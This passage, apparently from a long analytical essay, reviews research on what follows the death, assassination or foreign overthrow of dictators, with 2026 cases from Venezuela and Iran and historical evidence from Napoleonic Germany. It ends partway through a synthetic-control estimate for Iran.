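Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the stability to the people the ruler leaves behind. Ministers and generals who are still serving a ruler when he dies have chosen, year after year, not to overthrow him. They have privileges to protect and could lose everything in a public fight over the succession, so they have strong reasons to settle on a successor quickly. In a coup or a revolt, by contrast, some of those people have already turned against the ruler.

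This explanation also shows why the contrast between 87 and 43 percent is a misleading measure of a death's effect. The "other exits" include coups and revolts, many of which people organised to end the regime. A better comparison would be with similar dictatorships in which the ruler lived, and the average lifetimes of regimes allow a rough version of it. If a typical regime lasts about fourteen years, around 7 percent should fall each year and around 30 percent over five years, whatever happens to the ruler. After natural deaths, 24 percent fell within five years. Rulers who died in office had been there for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for those who left in other ways, so their regimes were probably already sturdier than most. A death may therefore have raised the risk a little, but nothing here suggests that it usually raises it much.

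The finding that killing an autocrat helps can be partly reconciled with this, because a 13-point change is modest and leaves most countries where they were. But if a successful assassination adds 13 percentage points to the chance of a move toward democracy, at least 13 percent of such deaths must lead to one, while only about 4 percent of natural deaths led to a democracy by the following year.

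Some of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A country can move toward democracy while its regime survives. When Taiwan's president Chiang Ching-kuo died in January 1988, his vice-president took over and their party governed for another twelve years, but during that time the island got a freely elected parliament and a directly elected president. Researchers tracking regime survival would record continuity for most of that period, while those tracking institutions would record progress.

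Timing also matters. Natural death tends to come late, when the ruler's circle has had years to learn how to share the spoils, while an assassin may strike in a ruler's second year or in the middle of a crisis. Jones and Olken's comparison remains fair, because the countries where the assassin missed were in crisis as well, but it measures the effect of a leader's death in countries where people try to kill leaders. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that instability after a natural death was also more likely where there had been recent protests or coups, or where there was no strong party, army or royal family to manage the succession. About 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships collapsed when the ruler died, compared with 6 percent of those with stronger institutions.

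Both studies suggest that a leader's death matters most where a country is unsettled and its institutions are weak. Those are also the conditions in which a collapse is least likely to end well. Even so, most personalised regimes survived their leader's death.

Leaving an old dictator in place often means waiting for him to die. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) extended the data to 2019 and examined the period since the Cold War. Among personalist rulers who had governed for at least 20 years, 40 percent of exits were deaths in office, rising to half for those aged 65 or over. Protest removed another 20 percent. A dictator of at least 65 with 20 years in power typically ended up ruling for 30. So the realistic alternative to removing such a ruler now may be another decade of his rule, followed by a successor from his own circle.

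Such a successor can still turn on the old ruler's friends, and even a brutal shake-up at the top can leave the way a country chooses its rulers unchanged. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, in 2019 but kept much of the real power as head of the security council. During the unrest of January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested some of his allies, including the intelligence chief. Nazarbayev's family lost its standing and much of its wealth, and the rest of the elite hurried to declare their loyalty to Tokayev. In Zimbabwe, the army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017, when he seemed to be preparing to install his wife as his successor, but his party stayed in government.

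### Venezuela after Maduro

American forces seized Maduro on 3 January 2026 and took him to New York, where he has pleaded not guilty to drug-trafficking charges. For the people he left behind, this was somewhat like a leader's sudden natural death. Nobody in his own circle had openly overthrown him, and the remaining generals and ministers were largely the ones who had kept him in office. But unlike after a natural death, they also received instructions from Washington about oil policy.

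His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Her brother Jorge presides over the National Assembly, which their party controls. According to MercoPress, the constitution lets a vice-president stand in for 90 days, and the Assembly can extend this by another 90. If the Assembly declares the presidency permanently vacant, it can call an election. The party that might lose an election therefore controls whether one is called. When the 180 days ran out in early July, trade unions called protests against what they described as a "usurpation" of power. Rodríguez was still in office in December.

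In the 2024 presidential election, the electoral authority declared Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results, and copies of the tally sheets collected by the opposition showed its candidate, Edmundo González, well ahead. Maduro's removal has not put González, the apparent winner, in office.

Venezuela has not set a date for a new election either. On 29 October Rodríguez promised elections, guarantees for protesters and a review of court cases, but gave no timetable (Montero, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela, pero no fija fecha*). She also ruled out holding elections in the short term (Semana, *Delcy Rodríguez promete elecciones en Venezuela*, 2026). In November she told *The New Yorker* that she had never wanted to take part in elections, then answered "I don't know" when asked whether she would run (Mann, *Venezuela's Leader Leaves Her Candidacy Open*, 2026).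 There was still no date on 8 December (Lopez, *Maduro's Successor Calls Raid a New Start*, 2026).

There is a reasonable case that change has begun. Several of the best-known figures of the old government have lost their posts, including Vladimir Padrino López, who ran the defence ministry for eleven years and is now agriculture minister. The opposition leader María Corina Machado, who spent most of 2025 in hiding, held a public event in the city of Guanare on 5 December. El Día's *Delcy Rodríguez y María Corina Machado, en campaña electoral adelantada* (2026) describes both women as already campaigning for an election that nobody has called. The government has also softened its attitude to the raid, which it used to call an "act of aggression". La Verdad's *Delcy Rodríguez asegura que el 3 de enero fue "el principio* (2026) reported that Rodríguez called it "the beginning of the transformation"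 in an interview with *The New York Times*.

The case that the regime survived is stronger, at least so far. Tokayev's treatment of Nazarbayev's allies shows that insecure successors carry out reshuffles, even severe ones, to make the regime their own. Machado can hold rallies, but as El Día points out, only Rodríguez has the power to carry out a programme. Hers is called "Venezuela Renace" (Venezuela is reborn) and shares its name and rising-sun logo with the government's plan for rebuilding after the June earthquakes, so the posters and murals for one also advertise the other. She has also said that economic recovery must come before any political change, according to Perfil's *La presidenta interina de Venezuela Delcy Rodríguez definió la captura de Maduro* (2026). That might be sensible in a country still deep in debt, but it also lets her decide when the economy has recovered enough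 for voters to be allowed to replace her.

The American government doesn't seem to be in a hurry for Venezuela to hold elections. Rey Maté reported in September that it considered the country unready for them and had given priority to an oil agreement. Time titled its 2026 article on the relationship *How Delcy Rodríguez Went From Maduro Loyalist to Trump Proxy*. The leadership group may now include officials in Washington, which makes it harder to define what counts as a regime change. One could then argue that the regime did change in January, because the ruling party used to answer to itself and now answers partly to a foreign power, though no more to Venezuelans than before.

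It is harder to judge whether ordinary life has improved. According to El Día, the United States says it has passed on more than $12 billion to Venezuela from oil exports and other resources. This suggests that money is reaching the country and that Washington handles it first. Government supporters and the opposition have also clashed, after which the government proposed talks. The twin earthquakes of 24 June killed more than 2,500 people by the official count, and they will distort any comparison of the economy before and after Maduro. Neither a bad year for Venezuelans nor a recovery fed by reconstruction money would prove whether removing him was a mistake.

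### Iran after Khamenei

Ali Khamenei had been supreme leader since 1989 and was 86 when American and Israeli airstrikes killed him. Without the strikes, he would probably have died naturally before very long, and, judging by the record of other dictators, his regime would most likely have continued. The strikes may have changed when and how the succession happened more than its result.

The formal succession was complete within a week. The regime appointed his son Mojtaba, who had never held a government post but, according to Space War, was widely believed to be second-in-command in his father's office. An assembly of senior clerics chooses the supreme leader, so no popular vote was needed. The office, the clerical establishment and the Revolutionary Guards, the military force that the founders of the Islamic Republic created to protect it, all outlived the previous leader.

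By July the new leader had not appeared in public since his appointment, and he had missed the main funeral ceremonies for his father without sending even a written message, Hafezi and McDowall reported. Israeli officials said in August that he had survived the strike that killed his father but was badly wounded, according to Perry's *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (2026). The same article cites former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures who thought the Guards might now dominate the main decisions.

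Aljabiri (2026), in *From Clerical Rule to the Rule of Generals*, argues that the war has moved Iran from rule by clerics to rule by military commanders. If he is right, Iran is another case of one dictatorship replacing another. Generals might bargain with enemies whom a clerical leader would have refused to meet, and they might care less about religious law at home, but they might be just as ready to shoot protesters.

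Donald Trump has made an optimistic version of this argument. In June he said that the war had removed a "first set" and a "second set" of leaders and that the third was "very rational", Asharq Al-Awsat reported. By his account, the strikes removed part of the leadership group as well as the leader, and he thinks better people rose from below to replace them. He had an obvious interest in describing the war as a success. Mojtaba Khamenei's confrontational messages are evidence against Trump's view, but Khamenei never appears in public, so his messages are weak evidence of what the people in charge want.

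There is also reason to doubt that the clerics have lost control. In December, Oghbai wrote that the religious establishment was still working to build up Mojtaba's standing as a scholar. The exiled opposition group that published his article would like to portray the new leader as a fraud. But if his observation is accurate, it counts against the idea that generals have simply replaced clerics, because commanders who no longer needed religious approval would have little reason to promote a figurehead's credentials. The safest conclusion is that the institutions survived and the balance among them has probably shifted toward the military. That shift began years before the war, so it isn't clear how much of it Khamenei's death caused.

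There is more evidence of things getting worse than of things getting better. In early December the war was in its tenth month. Euro Times, which Aljabiri edits, reported 151 confirmed maritime incidents in the crisis around the Strait of Hormuz, an American blockade and an Iranian currency crisis. It also reported that Iran was still earning income from exports of refined oil products. Iran was threatening to retaliate against any attack on its energy facilities. Nine months after losing its leader of 36 years, the state could still fight and sell fuel, while households dealt with the falling rial.

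The killing should not be blamed for all of this, or credited with every later improvement. Khamenei died in the opening strike of a war. The bombing, the blockade and the loss of other senior officials would have put the regime under great strain even if he had survived, and his death might have caused as little disruption as Karimov's if he had died in a hospital. Jones and Olken could separate the effect of a leader's death from the effect of an attack by comparing the deaths with 192 attacks that leaders survived. There is no such comparison for Iran, so the effects of Khamenei's death cannot be separated from those of the war in the same way.

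## Governments overthrown by outside powers

Foreign governments removed both Maduro and Khamenei. Since the Napoleonic Wars, states have overthrown other states' governments more than a hundred times, and political scientists have counted the civil wars, new democracies and renewed conflicts that followed. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, compiles cases from two centuries and concludes that foreign overthrow makes civil war and the violent removal of later leaders more likely, and does not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening state and its target.

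### Which overthrows count

Downes and Jonathan Monten built an earlier version of the data with 107 cases, from Austria's removal of the revolutionaries who governed the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies in 1821 to the American overthrow of Saddam Hussein in 2003. According to Peceny (2014) in *Article Review 26*, they count cases in which one state's government uses force or pressure to drive another state's real leader from power and the target remains formally sovereign afterwards. This definition excludes failed attempts and conquests that end in annexation, but it includes successful covert operations, such as the coups in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. The book extends the list to 120 cases between 1816 and 2008.

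The name "regime change" is misleading here, because many of these cases would count only as a change of leader under the rules that Geddes and colleagues use. Downes sorts his cases into three kinds:

- The intervener replaces the leader and leaves the institutions alone, as in Venezuela this year.
- The intervener replaces the leader and also builds new institutions, which may be democratic or repressive.
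- The intervener restores a government that someone else recently overthrew, as the Allies did in Belgium and the Netherlands at the end of the Second World War.

### How often civil war follows

More than 40 percent of states targeted for regime change had a civil war within ten years, according to Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an extract from a 2011 essay by Downes. For comparison, James Fearon and David Laitin, in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), counted 127 civil wars that began in 161 countries between 1945 and 1999. That is just under 2 percent per country per year, or about 17 percent over ten years.

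The 17 percent figure is an average for all countries, including rich and stable ones. Foreign powers more often overthrow governments in weak states, where the risk is higher even without intervention. The rate for comparable states is therefore probably above 17 percent, and the added risk is probably smaller than the raw gap. The two counts also cover different periods.

To make a fairer comparison, Downes matched each target with countries from a similar region and with similar levels of development and democracy. Good Authority's *Foreign Imposed Regime Change and Civil War* describes an early version of this work. Civil war became clearly more likely when the intervener installed a new leader, but not when it restored one who had recently been overthrown. The risk was greatest in poor or ethnically divided countries and where the overthrow came with defeat in a war between states. The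 increased risk lasted long after the overthrow.

In *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, Peic and Reiter found that a foreign overthrow caused civil war almost only when it followed an interstate war and the intervener changed the institutions as well as the leader. In a later summary, *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* (2011), Reiter wrote that regime change after an interstate war makes civil war eight times more likely. For a country with an ordinary risk of 1 percent a year, the risk would rise to 8 percent a year, and the chance of civil war over five years would rise from about 5 percent to about 34 percent.

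| | Downes | Peic and Reiter |
|---|---|---|
| Overthrows covered | 1816–2008 | about 1915–2004 |
| Time allowed for a civil war to start | ten years for the 40 percent figure | five years |
| Most dangerous kind | new leader, old institutions | new leader and new institutions, after an interstate war |

The studies may disagree partly because they track countries for different lengths of time. The American-backed coup in Guatemala in 1954 involved no interstate war, and the rebellion that opened the country's long civil war broke out in November 1960, too late for a five-year count but within a ten-year one. The result on institutions also depends on the measure used. When Peic and Reiter tried another measure of imposed institutional change, they found no statistically significant link with civil war.

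This literature therefore doesn't show whether removing only the leader is safer than rebuilding the whole system. But both studies find that overthrow after a military defeat is especially risky, which is the situation an invader creates.

### The defeated army scatters

One of the two mechanisms Downes uses to explain the violence starts with the speed of the invader's victory. A strong invader can beat a weak state's army in weeks, but many of the defeated soldiers never formally surrender and take their weapons home or into the countryside. They have lost their pay and status, and they expect little from a government their enemy installed. Their former commanders can regroup them in mountains or jungle, or across a border where the invader hesitates to follow. The new government then faces experienced fighters before it has a working army of its own.

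An overthrown government's soldiers may keep fighting after an invasion. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and quickly defeated the Khmer Rouge in conventional battles. Pol Pot, other senior leaders and many of their fighters escaped to hideouts near the Thai and Laotian borders. From there they fought for a decade against the occupying troops and the government that Vietnam had installed under Heng Samrin. Former Iraqi soldiers also took up arms after the American invasion of 2003.

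Peic and Reiter emphasise the damage to the state beyond the loss of its ruler. War wrecks roads, power stations and ministries, and victors often dismiss the people who know how to run them. People have less reason to support a government against insurgents if it can't supply water or electricity, and a government can't stop insurgents from organising if it can't police the countryside.

Peic and Reiter could not confirm statistically that occupation forces make civil war more likely, although Reiter thinks that foreign troops provoke resistance. In one check, they added to their analysis 15 countries that foreign powers occupied or absorbed around the Second World War, including Norway and Ethiopia. A civil war began in only one of them, Yugoslavia. But most of these occupations were brutal, and fear may have suppressed revolts that a milder occupier would have faced.

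The breakup of the army can't explain the civil wars that follow covert coups, because a coup usually leaves the army intact and often depends on its help.

### The new ruler has two masters

The other mechanism applies to coups as well as invasions. A foreign state installs a ruler because it wants something from him, such as a military base, a trade concession or help against an enemy. His own public and officers often want something else. They may rebel or overthrow him if he delivers what his patron wants, but if he sides with them, the patron may cut off his money, arm his rivals or remove him.

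Suppose policies run from 0, which the ruler's public wants, to 10, which his patron wants. If the patron will abandon him at anything below 6 and his own army will revolt at anything above 4, no policy is safe. If the army would tolerate anything up to 7, he could survive by staying between 6 and 7. The danger therefore depends on how far apart the two sides are and how much each will tolerate.

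After the 1954 coup in Guatemala, the country's rulers repeatedly sided with their patron, the United States. They took back much of the land that the ousted president, Jacobo Árbenz, had transferred to peasants from large owners, including the American company United Fruit. The first of these rulers, Carlos Castillo Armas, was assassinated in 1957. A later president, Miguel Ydígoras Fuentes, angered many of his own officers by letting the CIA train Cuban exiles in Guatemala for the Bay of Pigs invasion. Their anger contributed to a rebellion in 1960, which led to a civil war that lasted more than 30 years and killed about 200,000 people.

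Rwanda helped Laurent Kabila overthrow Mobutu Sese Seko in the Congo in 1997, and many Congolese then regarded Kabila as Rwanda's puppet. He sided with the public over Rwanda and ordered Rwandan troops out of the country in July 1998. Within days, Rwanda was backing a new rebellion against him.

The same reasoning suggests when an installed ruler might last. A restored leader may have supporters at home who don't owe their positions to the foreign power. A dictatorship backed by a foreign dictatorship can repress people who object, as the Soviet Union's allies in eastern Europe did for decades. A common enemy can also bring the public closer to the foreign power. David Edelstein, a scholar of military occupations, argues that fear of the Soviet Union did this in occupied Germany and Japan, according to a review of the research by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank opposed to most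 armed regime change.

A patron can promise to protect its ruler for as long as necessary, but local opponents have reason to doubt that promise. The Dish's *Regime Change Rarely Works* (2011) quotes Downes as saying that interveners often lack the will to stay when they face violent resistance, which encourages their opponents to keep fighting. Both the ruler and his opponents know that the public will still be there after the patron's troops leave.

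### When democracy follows

In *Forced to Be Free?* (2013), Downes and Monten tested whether foreign overthrow brings democracy. On average, target states democratised little more than similar states that had kept their governments, and they were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. Democratic interveners were no more successful at bringing democracy than authoritarian ones, and the United States was no more successful than other democracies. Downes and Monten summarised their results for policymakers in the Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*. According to the Cato Institute's review, three of the 28 American cases produced a lasting democracy.

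Removing the leader while leaving the rest of the system in place was the least promising approach. Countries did better when the intervener took practical steps to build democratic institutions, such as sponsoring elections, but only if the country already had a developed economy, few ethnic and social divisions, and earlier experience of democracy. Interveners also succeeded when they restored a democracy that a foreign army had interrupted, as in France in 1944. But France already had parties, courts and voters used to elections, so its recovery is weak evidence that interveners can build a democracy where none existed.

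Downes and Monten point out that poor and weak states are the easiest to overthrow but also the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

The evidence that building institutions helps is weaker than the policy advice implies. Peceny notes that such efforts are clearly associated with democracy, both in a simple comparison and in a model of all 6,618 observations. When Downes and Monten compare targets only with matched countries, the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that a link this strong would appear by chance as often as one time in ten if the efforts had no effect. Matching better avoids comparing unlike countries, but it leaves far fewer observations, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

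Interveners may also fail to produce democracy because they don't want it. In *Intervention and Democracy*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs (2006) start from the intervening leader's need to stay in power. Voters at home reward that leader for winning concessions from the target state, such as secure oil supplies or support against an enemy. An elected government has to satisfy a large public and may refuse to grant them. A dictator needs only a small circle of supporters, so a foreign power can offer him less in return for his cooperation. Even a democracy that values elections may therefore find a friendly autocrat more useful.

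Bueno de Mesquita and Downs tested this argument on interventions by democracies, autocracies and the United Nations. They compared how democratic each country later became with an estimate of how democratic it would have become without the intervention. As they predicted, intervention generally brought little improvement and often did damage. Their cases include interventions in civil wars and disputes that did not overthrow a government, so the findings are evidence about foreign force in general.

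The theory doesn't fit every case. Peceny observes that several democracies made serious efforts to build democratic institutions, which the theory would not predict. But in a response to Downes that The Dish quotes, Fearon doubted that American leaders are typically unaware of the risks of overthrowing governments. If they know that democracy may not follow and go ahead anyway, they probably have another goal.

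If most past interveners weren't trying to build a democracy, their average record understates what a serious attempt could achieve. James Dobbins and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation argue that the time, troops and money devoted to the effort matter most. But Downes and Monten's results suggest that effort helps mainly in countries that already had a good chance of becoming democratic.

Interfering in elections does not seem to be a safe substitute for force. According to the Cato Institute, Dov Levin found that foreign help makes the favoured party more likely to win but reduces democracy over time. In Guyana, Forbes Burnham's party kept winning by using methods of electoral fraud it had learned from the CIA, and the country became a dictatorship.

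### Relations between the two states

Many interveners would accept a dictatorship if it stopped threatening them. Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, find that foreign-imposed regime change damages relations between the intervener and the target state more often than it improves them. They studied pairs of states from 1816 to 2000 and measured militarised disputes, which range from threats and shows of force to full-scale war.

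*Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?* (Hashimoto, 2017) found that the results varied with the kind of overthrow. When the intervention was open, disputes became more common after imposed changes of leader, became less common after restorations, and changed little where the intervener also created new institutions. Covert overthrows of every kind led to more disputes.

Hashimoto thinks the reasonable conclusion is "virtually no effect", because many of the estimates are fragile and the increases are only 0.5 to 2 percentage points a year. He is right about the fragility, but two points a year is not trivial, since over ten years it would mean about one extra dispute for every five interventions. Even no change would disappoint an intervener hoping for a reliable friend.

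Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter studied wars between states since 1914 and found that peace lasted significantly longer when the victor imposed a new government on the loser. Reiter calls this a more reliable way to keep the peace than sending peacekeepers.

The two findings can both be right, because the studies make different comparisons. After a war, leaving the old government in power often means facing an angry enemy that may rearm, while forgoing a covert operation against a country at peace may mean only a tense relationship. Some defeated countries may also stay peaceful only because they are too weak or too divided to fight anyone abroad. In 2011, Reiter gave Iraq and Afghanistan as examples, expecting them to cause plenty of trouble but not to attack their neighbours.

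### Troubled countries to begin with

Interveners rarely overthrow the governments of calm, prosperous countries, so the choice of targets could in principle explain the whole 40 percent rate of civil war. Even without intervention, the expected rate would be 40 percent if three-quarters of the targets had a 50 percent chance of civil war in the next decade and the rest had a 10 percent chance.

Downes replies that when a new leader takes over, the link with civil war survives matching. But no data set records a secret plan for a coup or a hidden split in the officer corps, so matching can't account for them. Yearly data also can't show which came first when a civil war and an intervention begin in the same year, as Good Authority noted during the fighting in Libya in 2011.

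Hashimoto makes a similar criticism of the work on relations between states. Countries that try to overthrow each other's governments are already unusually hostile, and the study's control variables probably miss much of that hostility because they predict disputes poorly.

The choice of controls can also bias a result in the other direction. In a review of *Catastrophic Success*, James Lee Ray faults Downes for controlling for variables that the overthrow itself may have changed. If an invasion causes civil war by destroying the state's capacity to govern, controlling for that capacity removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

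This objection weakens the exact numbers more than the overall finding. Besides the correlation, historians can trace the sequence of events in particular countries, from a beaten army to a jungle insurgency or from a reversed land reform to a mutiny. These histories are strong evidence that foreign overthrow sometimes causes civil war, but they can't establish how much of the 40 percent it causes.

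### Cases the lists leave out

A government deciding whether to overthrow another can't know that it will succeed, so failed attempts need to be counted, just as failed assassinations do. According to the Cato Institute, Lindsey O'Rourke found that covert operations during the Cold War replaced the leader 39 percent of the time, and overt ones 66 percent of the time. If about one success in nine leads to a lasting democracy, as in the American record, then about 4 percent of covert attempts and 7 percent of overt ones would do so. These estimates are rough because they combine different sets of cases.

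Downes and O'Rourke partly answer the objection by including 32 failed covert attempts alongside 25 successful ones. They argue that failure can turn a tense relationship into open hostility. They did not compile a list of failed overt attempts to compare with the 95 successes, because they presumed there were too many. Hashimoto adds that a failed attempt might have the benefit of showing that the intervener is willing to sacrifice a lot to get its way.

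O'Rourke found a civil war within ten years in roughly 40 percent of covert Cold War cases, and mass killing by the government in more than 55 percent. The mass killing figure covers the period after each attempt, and most attempts failed, so many of these countries may have kept their old rulers. These percentages don't show whether failed plots themselves lead to violence, perhaps because the surviving ruler takes revenge, or whether the plotters chose countries that were already violent.

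Peceny worries mainly that the definition excludes some successes. The Dayton Accords, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, involved foreign force and a new political system but did not remove the leader. Several countries became consolidated democracies after United Nations peacekeeping missions. In El Salvador and the Philippines, the United States pushed friendly governments to liberalise without deposing them. Including such cases would make outside intervention look better, but including failures, such as American support for the losing side in Angola, would make it look worse. Peceny suspects that the two would roughly cancel out, but says that nobody can know without counting them.

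Researchers also disagree about how to classify the cases already on the list. In *Replication data for*, a published critique, Nomikos recoded some of Downes and Monten's cases as imposed democratization and repeated the analysis. Downes and Monten took part in the debate that followed in *Correspondence* (Nomikos, Downes and Monten, 2013). The matched result on building institutions is so close to the usual threshold that reclassifying even a few cases could matter.

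Critics of American foreign policy want a longer list for other reasons. *Overthrowing Governments Is a Giant Failure*, a review on the antiwar website World Beyond War, calls Downes's selection too narrow and faults it for omitting the fall of Ukraine's government in 2014, which the site regards as an American-backed coup. Crowds, defecting politicians and foreign support often all contribute to a ruler's fall, so any list depends on a judgement about which was decisive.

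Even a perfect list would mix very different events. World Beyond War gives Downes's totals as 33 interventions for the United States, 16 each for Britain and the Soviet Union, 14 for Prussia and Germany, and 11 for France. Guatemala comes next with eight, several of them from the nineteenth century, when it repeatedly installed presidents in neighbouring Honduras and El Salvador. The average result across all these cases is a poor forecast for an air campaign against a large modern state. Dividing the cases into three kinds helps, but it leaves fewer in each, and the disagreement with Peic and Reiter over which kind is most dangerous shows how unstable findings from the smaller groups can be.

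### Overthrow compared with the alternatives

Tod Lindberg, replying to Downes in Boston Review, accepts that regime change seldom works well but objects that the research leaves out the consequences of not intervening. He argues that governments usually attempt an overthrow when they consider the other regime's behaviour intolerable. To show that they are wrong, a critic has to prove both that the overthrow had bad results and that tolerating the behaviour would have been better.

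Downes would reserve regime change for exceptional cases and otherwise prefer diplomacy and other forms of influence. Reiter, who defends the alternatives in more detail, argues that deterrence has kept even nuclear-armed states from attacking their neighbours, and that sanctions and inspections had essentially rid Iraq of weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Mary Kaldor, also writing in Boston Review, would have outside powers support protesters and use force only for humanitarian ends, such as stopping genocide.

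In February 2011, Reiter cited Libya as a country that had given up its pursuit of such weapons under international pressure. By the end of that year, rebels with NATO air support had overthrown and killed Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's state news agency cited his fall as proof that a country needs nuclear weapons to deter attack. Overthrowing one ruler can thus make others less willing to disarm, a harm that studies of the target state don't measure.

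Deterrence and inspections address threats to other countries, but they do much less for people whose own government is killing them. In Cambodia, the Vietnamese invasion ended the mass killing under the Khmer Rouge. The invasion is a failure in a count of civil wars because a decade of insurgency followed, but few Cambodians would have been safer without it.

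## Effects on institutions and income over decades

Most of the evidence on foreign overthrow covers the first five or ten years. That is long enough to see a civil war begin, but perhaps too short to see slow damage or to judge whether new laws and courts were worth having. To find out whether a transition that looks bad after five years can look good after fifty, economists need cases they can follow that long. They have argued at length about one such case, the French occupation of Germany after the Revolution of 1789.

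### German territories under French rule

Between 1792 and 1815 French armies took over much of western and northern Germany and pushed aside many of its princes, bishops and city oligarchs. The French brought in a civil code that made people equal before the law, ended what was left of serfdom, and let peasants buy their way out of feudal dues. They also abolished the guilds, which had controlled entry to most trades and had delayed the use of spinning machines in Cologne and Aachen.

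In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), the economists Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson asked whether the occupied places were better off a century later. Countries usually choose their own reforms, so it is hard to tell whether reform caused growth or growth led to reform. In this case an invader imposed the reforms, and it chose territory for military and ideological reasons rather than for its economic promise.

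They compared 19 German territories, eight of which the French had ruled for between 3 and 19 years. As a stand-in for income they used the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000, since only places with productive farms and good transport could feed large towns. Their basic equation is:

urban share = territory effect + year effect + α × years of French rule

The territory effect absorbs permanent differences, such as a good river, and the year effect absorbs whatever happened everywhere in Germany. They estimated a separate α for each date. Multiplying it by 19 gives the estimated difference for the territories that the French held longest, compared with the starting point in 1700. For Germany west of the river Elbe the results are:

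| Year | Difference in urban share after 19 years of French rule |
|---|---|
| 1750 | −9 percentage points |
| 1800 | −5 |
| 1850 | −3 |
| 1875 | +8 |
| 1900 | +12 |

In 1850, a generation after the French had left, there was still no sign of a benefit, but by 1900 it was large. Acemoglu and Cantoni think the reforms mattered once the Industrial Revolution reached continental Europe in the second half of the century, because the right to open a factory was of little use before there were machines to put in it.

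The occupied territories were already catching up between 1750 and 1800, so part of the later gain might have come anyway. But they gained about 5 points in that period, compared with about 15 between 1850 and 1900, and the result barely changed when Acemoglu and Cantoni controlled for each territory's urban share in 1750.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Neither the 1875 nor the 1900 estimate is significant on its own. The estimates after 1800 are jointly significant at about the 5 percent level, but not when small and large territories have equal weight. Acemoglu and Cantoni conclude that the evidence against lasting harm is fairly clear, but that the benefits are significant only in some versions of the analysis. They add that faster growth would not make the occupation good for the people who lived through it.

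In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old dynasties came back after Napoleon's defeat and reversed most of the reforms. The largest part of the Rhineland went to Prussia, but a new local elite there owed its position to the French codes and fought successfully to keep them. Acemoglu and Cantoni suggest that the French reforms may have worked because they weakened the old elites in so many ways at once that a full return was impossible.

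### Reforms or coal?

Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, reject nearly all of this. They argue that Acemoglu and Cantoni got the history of the reforms wrong. Kopsidis and Bromley drop the abolition of serfdom, which had practically disappeared from much of western Germany before the French came, and correct 31 of the remaining 57 dates. For example, Acemoglu and Cantoni date the civil code in southern Bavaria to 1900, when a single code took effect across Germany. Kopsidis and Bromley use 1818, because the new constitutions of the south German states had already established the rule of law.

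The corrections make a big difference to the average number of years that the reforms had been in force by 1850:

| | Acemoglu and Cantoni | Kopsidis and Bromley |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied territories | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Unoccupied, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Unoccupied, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

If the new dates are right, most of Germany reformed at about the same time, with or without French soldiers. A promise of equality in a constitution may have changed less than a working civil code, so 1818 could be too early a date for reform. But 1900 is surely too late, since most German states had modern business and banking laws decades earlier.

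The new dates weaken the explanation more than they weaken the original comparison. The figures on towns depend only on how long the French stayed, so the finding that the occupied territories grew faster after 1850 still holds, but the reason for it is an open question.

Kopsidis and Bromley think coal is the explanation. Three of the 19 territories became major coal producers by 1900, and the French had ruled two of them, the Rhineland and Mark, which lies in the Ruhr basin. The coal was there long before Napoleon, and miners could reach the deep seams needed for steelmaking only after 1830, with English technical help. Acemoglu and Cantoni had got similar estimates when they left out Mark, though these were no longer jointly significant. That check doesn't rule out coal, because it still includes the Rhineland, which had both coal and the longest occupation.

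The coal model has problems too. It uses the share of workers in farming to help explain the growth of towns, which is close to measuring the same change twice. It also leaves out French occupation, so it can't show that occupation made no difference once coal is taken into account. And Kopsidis and Bromley understate the share of Germans who lived under the French for more than six years. They put it at 5 percent, but their own population figures give about 14 percent.

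Patents are less directly linked to coal than town growth is. *The Impact of Institutions on Innovation* (Donges, Meier and Silva, 2021) found that around 1900 the counties occupied longest had more than twice as many patents per head as unoccupied ones. The gap was wider in chemicals and electrical engineering. The civil code and the end of the guilds seem to have mattered more than the rural reforms.

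Donges and colleagues also point out that Prussia had hoped to receive prosperous Saxony after the war but got Rhineland-Westphalia instead, which later became more inventive than Saxony. This is good evidence that people at the time didn't expect the occupied west to pull ahead. It is weaker evidence against coal as the explanation, because nobody in 1815 could have known how valuable the deep seams would become. Donges and colleagues accept that conscription, confiscated supplies and the blockade of British trade may have reduced innovation in the short run.

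The German evidence suggests that the occupation did no lasting economic harm and may have helped the economy. But if it did help, the benefit took about sixty years to appear.

### Iran without its revolution

In Germany, researchers could use the unoccupied territories as a comparison. When a revolution changes a whole country, no unaffected part remains to compare, and any single neighbour will differ in too many ways. The synthetic control method uses a weighted mix of other countries to estimate what would have happened without the revolution. Researchers choose the weights so that the mix closely tracks the country before the revolution. The gap between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

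Farzanegan (2022), in *The Economic Cost of the Islamic Revolution and War for Iran*, used the method to estimate what Iranians lost between 1978 and 1988, when clerics replaced the shah and Iraq invaded. He matched income per head and related measures, such as investment and life expectancy, over the years 1970 to 1977. According to his summary in Bourse & Bazaar's *What Were the Economic Costs of the Islamic Revolution* (2020), the mix that fitted best was:

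Synthetic Iran = 56% Tunisia + 16% Venezuela + 13% Saudi Arabia + 12% Oman + 1.6% Algeria (and a small remainder)

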